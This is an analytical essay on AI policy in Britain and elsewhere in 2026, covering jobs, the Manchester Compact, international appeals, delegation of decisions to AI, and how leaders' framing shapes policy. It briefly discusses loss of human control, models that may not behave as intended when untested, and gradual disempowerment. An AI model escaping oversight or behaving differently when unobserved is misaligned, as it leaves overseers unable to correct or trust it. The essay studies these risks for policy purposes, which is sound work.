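The 10 million would be nearly a third of everyone in work in Britain, a more ambitious target than most countries have set. But the target measures attendance, not whether anyone finds or keeps a job. Some courses take less than 20 minutes. A payroll clerk who finishes one counts towards the total and might work faster with an AI assistant, but the course won't prepare her for a different job.

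The training target dates from January 2026, when Starmer was still prime minister. That month, his government also set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor the effects on employment. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that Burnham's government has since disbanded the science and technology department, which led to questions in Parliament about the government's AI strategy and funding. Western's answer mentions the economics institute and an AI Taskforce, launched in July under Narayan to use AI for growth, but not the Future of Work Unit.

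Jason Stockwood, then the investment minister, told the Financial Times in January that Britain might need some form of basic income, along with lifelong retraining, to ease the transition for people in disappearing industries. He said people in government were discussing the idea but that it was not official policy. The foreign trials of basic income would offer only limited guidance because none took place in an economy short of work. Narayan has promised that the government "will never leave working people to bear the cost of this change", but he did not name a payment, tax or fund that would fulfil the promise.

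In a lecture on 30 November, published as *A modern Britain* (Jones, 2026), the Labour MP Darren Jones cited estimates from the Windfall Trust, a group that studies the economic effects of AI. By these estimates, AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, depending on how fast employers adopt it. The Treasury could lose up to £50 billion in tax from workers and spend up to £20 billion more on welfare. Together, those maximum amounts exceed last year's defence budget.

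If the highest figures all belong to the same scenario, the state would lose about £7,100 in tax and spend only about £2,900 more on benefits for each affected worker. That extra spending is less than the basic rate of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, which pays a single adult a little over £5,000 a year before help with rent. Many people who lose their jobs would get nothing from it because they have savings or a partner who earns. The estimate therefore reflects how little of a lost wage British benefits replace as much as how many people would claim them.

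Jones also worries that much of the income from AI will go to American companies, which Britain can't easily tax. South Korea, by contrast, can tax its chipmakers. Jones wants Britain to create more AI of its own, and Kendall wants much more money for British AI companies. A larger British AI industry might help the Treasury in the long run, but it would do little for any clerks who lose their jobs in 2028.

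In one of the 2030 scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in the summer, only half of workers replaced by AI find new jobs, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Freedman, who writes about British policy, thinks youth unemployment could then reach 30 to 40 per cent. He and Kendall point out that Alan Milburn's recent report for the government on youth unemployment assumes plenty of jobs will be available. Freedman complains that nobody has prepared a backup plan in case they aren't.

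Burnham's warning had not changed any of this by early December, though a few days is too short a time to expect new employment policy. Every measure in Western's answer was older than the warning. The Budget gave the economics institute £23 million and gave testing and cyber defence about 22 times as much, although this comparison leaves out the benefits that unemployed people can already claim. Freedman mentions reports of a last-minute scramble to add AI to the government's ten-year plan. The plan will be a better indication of whether concern about losing control of AI also draws attention to jobs. That concern could just as easily draw attention away from them. Kendall wrote on the day of Burnham's announcement that jobs were "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern".

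### Other appeals in November

Burnham's call followed two other international appeals that month. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

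Google and Meta had signed the White House accord in September, so they are willing to make some voluntary safety commitments. The accord and the Paris Call overlap, since both rely on outside checks that no government enforces. The absence of the United States and China matters more, because without them the Paris Call can reach some American companies directly but can't commit the governments that have legal power over them.

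On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline falls in the same month as the British G20 summit. Guterres's plan would be more globally representative because it would include countries that have no seat at the G20 but will be affected by AI. It would also bring far more governments into the negotiations, and he can't oblige any of them to take part.

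Burnham's route has a practical advantage over both because the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, belong to the G20 and will at least take part in negotiating the Manchester Compact. But the Paris Call uses wording like "where appropriate", which lets a company decide when outsiders may test its models. If Burnham accepts the same wording to win American and Chinese support, the third guardrail will add almost nothing to what companies already do.

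### Who should decide once AI decides better

All these appeals assume that people should stay in charge. In late November the leaders of several AI companies argued about whether they always should. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some people at Anthropic think humanity will eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

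Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

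None of the four men publicly favoured a handover, and all four companies offer AI agents that act with less and less supervision. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios had cited his earlier remarks about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Driving involves such decisions, so he can consistently support leaving them to AI while opposing AI governing society.

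The distinction between tasks and governing is harder to apply to public decisions. Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions refuses a disabled man's benefit claim and he appeals to a tribunal. Assessing his medical evidence looks like a task and deciding whether the state will support him looks like governing, but an AI system that assessed the evidence reliably would in practice also make the decision.

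The case for letting AI decide is that people often decide badly. In Britain, claimants win well over half of the disability benefit appeals that go to a hearing, which suggests that many of the original refusals were mistaken. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared an algorithm with New York judges who decided which defendants to jail before trial. It estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. If an AI system can do that much better, insisting on a human judge means jailing some people without reducing crime.

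Adding a human check doesn't necessarily improve results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than the people, adding people tended to make the results worse.

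An AI system might decide 95 of 100 appeals correctly. If an official reviews them and changes eight, correcting two of the five mistakes but overturning six correct decisions, only 91 end up right. More than half of her changes would have to be right to improve on the AI's results. Human review is also difficult when AI works quickly. A researcher who has a 40-hour week to approve 10,000 AI-run experiments has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little time to review them properly.

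The strongest arguments against delegation are about who chooses the aim and who answers for the result. The New York algorithm could reduce crime or the number of prisoners, but it couldn't determine which the city should prioritize. That is a political choice, and voters disagree about it even when they have the same facts. Voters can also remove a minister whose choices they dislike, which they can't do to a model. A minister who always follows a model's advice can blame it when things go wrong.

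Errors also spread further when one system makes every decision. Bad judges make different mistakes, and another judge may correct them. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, in cases that relied on figures from the Horizon accounting system. The software was faulty, but defendants struggled to prove this because the law presumed that computers worked properly. Horizon was ordinary software, and a far more capable system would make fewer mistakes of that kind, but people might also question it less.

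Britain has already moved some way towards delegating decisions to computers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations can now use such decisions more widely, provided that they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. This is sensible for many routine cases, because staff need to deal only with the decisions that people contest. It works only if those staff have the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the computer. The arrangement is also in slight tension with Burnham's demand for control "at every level", unless control means the power to step in rather than a duty to approve every decision.

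Kendall interprets it roughly that way for AI research. She doesn't want to stop AI from helping to improve AI, but she thinks people must never leave the process altogether. A workable version for government would let AI decide individual cases that people can check and reverse, while elected politicians choose the aims and keep the power to switch the system off. AI would not be allowed to make decisions that nobody can undo, such as launching a weapon, or any decision about its own powers.

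The case for delegation depends on knowing that the system decides better than people and will keep doing so when nobody is testing it. De Zoete and Burnikell say in the institute's letter that no method can ensure that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend, so for now governments can't be sure of the second point. A government can measure an AI system's accuracy on disability appeals by having judges decide a sample of the same cases. It can't use a similar test for advice on whether to go to war, because it can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

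Better testing would weaken that objection, but another would remain. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people could lose influence over government even if no AI system ever seizes power. Jones describes the same dependence from the Treasury's side, where taxes on people's wages fund public services. He wants the gains from AI to keep going to workers and the public finances. On that view, jobs and control are parts of the same problem, but Burnham's announcement addresses only one of them.

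Taking a decision back from AI also requires people who still know how to make it. If AI heard every disability appeal for ten years, Parliament could restore human tribunals with a single vote, but it would have few experienced judges to put on them. Thousands of claimants would wait while new judges learned the work, the same delay that audit firms face when they stop hiring juniors.

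## How far leaders' framing shapes policy

Burnham warns about losing control of AI, and his government has put new money into testing it. Wong worries mainly about workers, and his government pays for their training. Each leader's framing may have shaped his government's policy, or he may have been describing a problem it already meant to tackle.

### Six countries compared

| Country | Leader's words | Problem named | Remedy proposed | Binding on anyone? | Money committed |
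|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Bigger than the Industrial Revolution" | Controls that would slow American AI | A new name, light regulation and a voluntary accord | Federal agencies, on wording only | None in the order or the accord |
| China | "Reshape the paradigms of human production and life" | Slow adoption, and job losses if officials manage it badly | Fast adoption with training, advance warnings and monitoring | Officials; companies only through older labour law | No figure in the October guidelines |
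| South Korea | "A portion of excess profits" for citizens | A few companies keeping the gains | A basic income grant; in practice, a public fund | Ministers, through the law behind the fund; no levy on companies | 201.5 trillion won, with about 39 trillion for programmes in 2027 |
| Singapore | "We will protect every worker" | Lost jobs and lost entry-level experience | Retraining and gradual adoption | State schools and driverless-taxi operators, but few other employers | S$200 million more for a union-run grant, plus existing training subsidies |
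| Australia | "AI in Australia's interests" | Companies using local power and creative work on their own terms | Mandatory standards | Nobody yet; Albanese hopes for a bill in early 2027 | None for displaced workers |
| United Kingdom | "A dangerous tipping point" | AI that people can't control | Four guardrails and a G20 compact | Ministers, but no AI developer | £500 million for testing and cyber defences |

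The problem a leader names is a fairly good predictor of the type of remedy he chooses, and a much better one than how powerful he says AI is. Trump and Burnham made the largest claims about AI's power, but neither has placed a new legal duty on the companies that develop it. Albanese, whose claims were among the most modest, has promised the widest set of duties.

South Korea does not fit the first pattern. Lee complained of concentrated profits, but the fund uses tax that companies already owed and pays no general dividend. It is also by far the largest commitment. The programmes for 2027 come to about 765,000 won (roughly $580) per resident, compared with about £7 for Britain's £500 million and about S$33 for Singapore's S$200 million. These sums pay for very different things, and Singapore's figure excludes existing spending on training. Still, leaders' framing can't account for a gap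 that wide, and South Korea had a tax windfall to spend.

China also complicates the link between leaders' framing and policy. Its employment guidelines don't mention machines that surpass people, but they cover hiring, training, dismissals, benefits and monitoring. No other government in the table has tried to cover as much of working life in one plan.

### Words, interests or voters

If a leader's description of AI drives policy, the policy should change after the description does. Trump's renaming of AI comes close to isolating this effect, because the president, the companies and the law were the same a week before the order and a week after it. His position on regulation didn't change. He had already rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in the White House order of June. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the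 renaming as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", which would suggest that the argument over policy led to the new name.

This tests only the name, though, and Trump's underlying frame is older. In November 2025 he wrote that America was in a "race for global technology dominance" in an order launching a programme to speed up science with AI, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). A month later he opened another order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by promising "dominance across many domains". Because he has used this language throughout, nobody can compare his policy with and without it.

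A second explanation is that economic interests drive both what leaders say and the policies they adopt. In that case, the two should change together when a country's economic position changes. South Korea fits this explanation well. Chip profits provided the money and started the argument over who should have it, and Lee stopped short of a levy because he feared losing the companies. Parliament's budget office expects the windfall to be over by 2029. If this explanation is right, talk of sharing AI wealth should fade at about the same time.

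The United States reversed its approach to AI chip exports under Donald Trump, while its obvious interest, rivalry with China, and its leaders' language stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. Joe Biden's officials believed in the rivalry as firmly as Trump's do, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. From October 2022 they restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some of them thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Trump's advisers talk about the same race but conclude that America wins by selling its chips and software as widely as possible.

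The people with access to the White House did change. According to Transformer, officials from research centres concerned with catastrophic risk were behind Biden's export controls, while investors and companies with products to sell shaped Trump's approach. The article's publisher gets most of its money from a foundation that also funded some of those research centres, a connection it discloses. If the account is right, policy depends on the interests of particular companies and networks, and "the national interest" is too broad a term to be much use in predicting it.

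Singapore's interest comes from its dependence on foreign technology. The Bennett School (2026), a school of public policy at Cambridge, points out that countries rely on overseas companies for data, models and applications, and on imported parts for their networks. But Australia and Britain also import much of their AI, and their policies differ from Singapore's. Singapore trains workers, while Australia plans rules for companies and Britain tests models. Dependence explains what these governments can't easily do, such as tax a developer in California, better than it explains what they chose to do.

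The third possibility is that public pressure drives both leaders' framing and policy. Governments would adopt what worried voters ask for, and leaders would change their tone at about the same time. Singapore fits reasonably well, since Wong spoke openly of workers' anxiety while his government was expanding its support for them. China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders' fear of mass unemployment may have a similar effect. The United States fits badly, because seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet the administration has announced almost nothing in response since it adopted the new name.

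Pressure in America is also organised. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, is a statement "for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". More than 40 organisations have endorsed it, including several that would disagree about most other political questions. Among them are the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; the American Federation of Teachers; the Congress of Christian Leaders; Progressive Democrats of America; the Institute for Family Studies, which defends marriage and the traditional family; and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development.

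Burnham now uses words very similar to the declaration's, and Wong wrote in September that AI "must always remain under human control", but the resemblance doesn't show that the declaration influenced either man. Trump repeated his refusal to regulate three months after the declaration appeared. Groups like these may get further by bargaining with employers. After a strike in 2023, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union and another endorser, won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers, without waiting for Congress.

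Interests seem to explain most about how much a government can spend and whom it can compel, but they leave much open within those limits. Framing most plausibly matters where governments in similar positions chose differently, as Singapore, Australia and Britain did.

### Britain before and after the warning

The effect of framing is also hard to isolate in Britain, where the official tone changed from Starmer's optimism in June to Burnham's warning in November. By then the prime minister had changed, hackers had attacked a government department, and the technology had advanced.

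The last events came within four days, starting with the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions on Friday 27 November. On Saturday, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, about what they were seeing in their research. The AI Security Institute's letter arrived on Sunday, and Burnham gave his warning on Monday. Comparing June with November cannot separate these causes.

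Much of the government's position came before the warning, so the warning can't have caused it. In September, the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026) was already reporting the prime minister's interest in international rules. When Byrne questioned Burnham on 30 November, he noted that the prime minister had previously promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. He also said that many of Burnham's principles were in a report on AI safety published a fortnight earlier. The £500 million was already in the Budget. On the day, Burnham mainly added a cabinet committee, the name of the compact, and reviews prompted by the cyberattack.

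The warning could still affect later policy. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thinks that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Burnham's timetable "could shift dramatically". A bill that placed duties on AI developers would be the clearest sign that the warning had an effect, though another cyberattack before then would again make it hard to tell.

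### What wording does to survey respondents

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hear different descriptions. In a study of 2,500 British residents, Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, separated two messages that politicians usually mix. The first was that automation threatened people's own jobs. As respondents felt more vulnerable, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. The second, presented in a written passage, was that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense. Support for redistribution rose when respondents came to see the resulting inequality as unfair, and this effect was strongest among the better educated.

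Of the six leaders, only Lee has come close to the second message, in his remarks about excess profits. Wong's promise to protect every worker appeals to vulnerability, which did not increase support for redistribution in Jeffrey's experiment. If her results carry over to Korea, Lee chose the wording most likely to win support for sharing AI wealth. He still backed away from a levy, as one would expect if he worried more about companies' reactions than voters'.

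A much larger experiment used speeches. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read no speech. The others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

- The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
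- The pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether respondents would sign a petition on Change.org.

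| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

Opposite speeches thus produced a gap of about nine percentage points in the share of people who wanted politicians to act, which would be enough to swing many elections. But most people wanted politicians to intervene whichever speech they read, including about 61 per cent of those who read the optimistic one.

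The statements had weaker and less consistent effects on support for particular policies. All three slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. For these policies, reading about the subject at all seems to have mattered more than whether the statement was optimistic or pessimistic. Support for a robot tax was an exception. It was clearly higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one. The redistribution result doesn't isolate the effect on support for basic income, because it combines basic income with minimum wages, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits.

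Seeing the technology affects people differently from hearing a speech about it. In a study summarised by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the task they performed most often in their jobs. The videos changed workers' support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Apparently, people who see a machine do their work think more about the machine than about benefits for those it replaces. A government that wanted support for a basic income would probably have to argue for it separately.

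### Why governments may not react like respondents

The effects of the speeches didn't last. When Battiston and his colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had been elected and Germany's government had collapsed, which may have outweighed a few paragraphs from a fictional politician. Real leaders can repeat a message every week for years, though their opponents can respond just as often.

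Expressing an opinion also takes little effort. About 43 per cent of participants in the experiment said they meant to sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent of all participants did, or one in fourteen of those who had said they would. A respondent can agree to a new tax without having to do anything further, while a finance minister who agrees to one has to find the votes for it and deal with the companies that pay it. The fall in Korean shares in May shows how quickly investors in such companies can respond to a phrase.

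Wording can sway individual politicians. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues ran decision experiments with sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The legislators' willingness to take risks depended heavily on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses. A minister may well be as easy to sway as a voter, but ministers rarely decide alone or after hearing only one description, and they have officials whose job includes presenting the opposing case.

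Leaders also choose their own words, which is the most basic obstacle to applying these results. Random assignment lets a researcher conclude that the speech changed opinion. Trump spoke of a race for dominance and Burnham of a tipping point, presumably because that language suited policies they already favoured. If so, words and policy would correlate even if the words had no effect.

Voters' opinions could still influence governments indirectly, by changing which promises help politicians win office. The evidence suggests that promising to protect workers from AI helps little. *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) examined how voters respond to candidates who offer such protection. Battiston and his colleagues report that promises to shield workers from technology helped candidates less than promises about other economic shocks, such as companies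 moving jobs abroad. They think this helps to explain why parties had said so little about AI. Their survey predates the events of 2026, though, and leaders have since said much more about AI.

### The language of a race

Researchers have for years criticised the kind of race talk that Trump uses. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the danger of talking about a race from the danger of running one. Even if nobody is racing, the talk can make caution look like losing and other countries' researchers look like opponents. If it convinces governments, a real race may follow, in which developers cut corners on safety to stay ahead. A country that won might then use its lead to dominate the rest. The paper suggests that leaders present AI as a shared project instead.

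Chatham House (2023) warned that a state in a hurry could sidestep ethical rules altogether if an advantage seemed urgent enough, or could keep them only as a way to get ahead. The second outcome is also risky, because a government that follows a rule only because it helps in the race has reason to drop the rule once it stops helping.

Companies have used competition with China as an argument against safeguards. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. Transformer reports that, during the campaign against it, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30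 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, to support requests that included looser copyright rules.

It is harder to show that the argument worked. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the campaign. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. Trump's order of December 2025 is a stronger example, because it uses American dominance to justify a task force that challenges state AI laws in court. But an administration that disliked regulation might have attacked the same laws anyway, citing costs to business.

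A Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded the project to help America compete with China, so it had no obvious motive to play down the appeal of a race. Most Americans still favoured safeguards after years of talk about an AI race, though support might have been higher without that talk. Only an experiment that randomly exposed some people to the race argument could measure the effect.

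The best evidence of harm concerns cooperation between countries. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American AI plan, which announced a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one person's account, and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to write the research behind the article, so it isn't independent of the earlier criticism. But the mechanism makes sense, because an official in Beijing who proposes slowing down has to explain why China should do so while its rival promises to win.

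The frame may also misrepresent China's aims. As the employment guidelines suggested, Beijing is more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in reaching AGI first. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose" AI and less suggestive of a fixed endpoint. If the United States bases its policy on a race to AGI, it would be preparing for a race that China has only partly joined, and could persuade China to join fully.

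### The case against planning around superintelligence

Some critics object to a frame that Trump and Burnham share, in which AI's growing power is the main factor that determines what happens to society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published an alternative, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), on 10 November, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of its effects.

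People differ in how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and a changed society. Many company chiefs take the potential seriously but give little weight to the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to overcome them. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, and they concentrate on slowing the technology because they assume nothing else could contain it. Others see the obstacles clearly but take the potential less seriously, and want to keep existing professions and procedures as they are.

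Kapoor and his colleagues want governments to take both seriously. Their main example is medicine, where enthusiasts say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptics are right but should also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. Wong's slow introduction of driverless taxis is a harder case for them. They accept that delay can give a government time to prepare, but they also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. By their standard, the delay would be justified only while Singapore uses it to retrain the drivers.

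Kapoor and colleagues want a wide range of defences against AI's dangers, and they call resilience, society's ability to keep working after a shock, the most neglected. Barker reports that after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Kanishka Narayan advised British people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". A second account helps whether the next attack comes from a teenager, a hostile state or an AI system that nobody controls, so people don't have to predict which is most likely.

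Their position has roots in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that AI was comparable to electricity or the internet, and that both utopians and pessimists were wrong to treat it as something like a separate species. They were particularly worried about drastic measures. If a government restricts powerful AI to a few licensed companies because it fears superintelligence, and superintelligence doesn't arrive, the government will have concentrated power and left everyone dependent on a handful of systems.

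The main reply is that governments must prepare before the danger is plain. The blogger oliviahelens argues this in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, and thinks the 2025 essay is popular largely because people would like it to be true. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law, build a payment system and train staff, and mass unemployment would follow the first clear signs by one year. The government would have to begin two years before those signs appeared. The AI Security Institute similarly warned Burnham that firm evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had started.

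Kapoor and his colleagues want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, rather than wait for it, so that governments get an early warning. They have begun by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team concludes that AI has improved very fast on tasks with answers that are easy to check but not on messy ones, and that the gap is growing.

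The reviewers' test may not give enough warning. It measures whether agents can do a whole research project well by themselves, but AI could speed up its own development considerably long before then by doing most of the steps while people do the rest. Anthropic described this kind of progress when it reported that AI led about a quarter of its research and development in August. The test also depends on companies letting outsiders see their internal work, and British officials have had trouble getting that access.

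The two sides disagree most about measures that would be harmful if the forecast turned out to be wrong, such as restricting AI to a few companies. Governments can start on other preparations without settling whether superintelligence is coming, because they would be useful either way. These include unemployment support that covers graduates who have never had a job, a requirement that laboratories report serious incidents, and paper procedures that let a benefits office keep paying people when its computers fail. The reply's point that preparations take years to set up holds even if AI turns out to be fairly normal.
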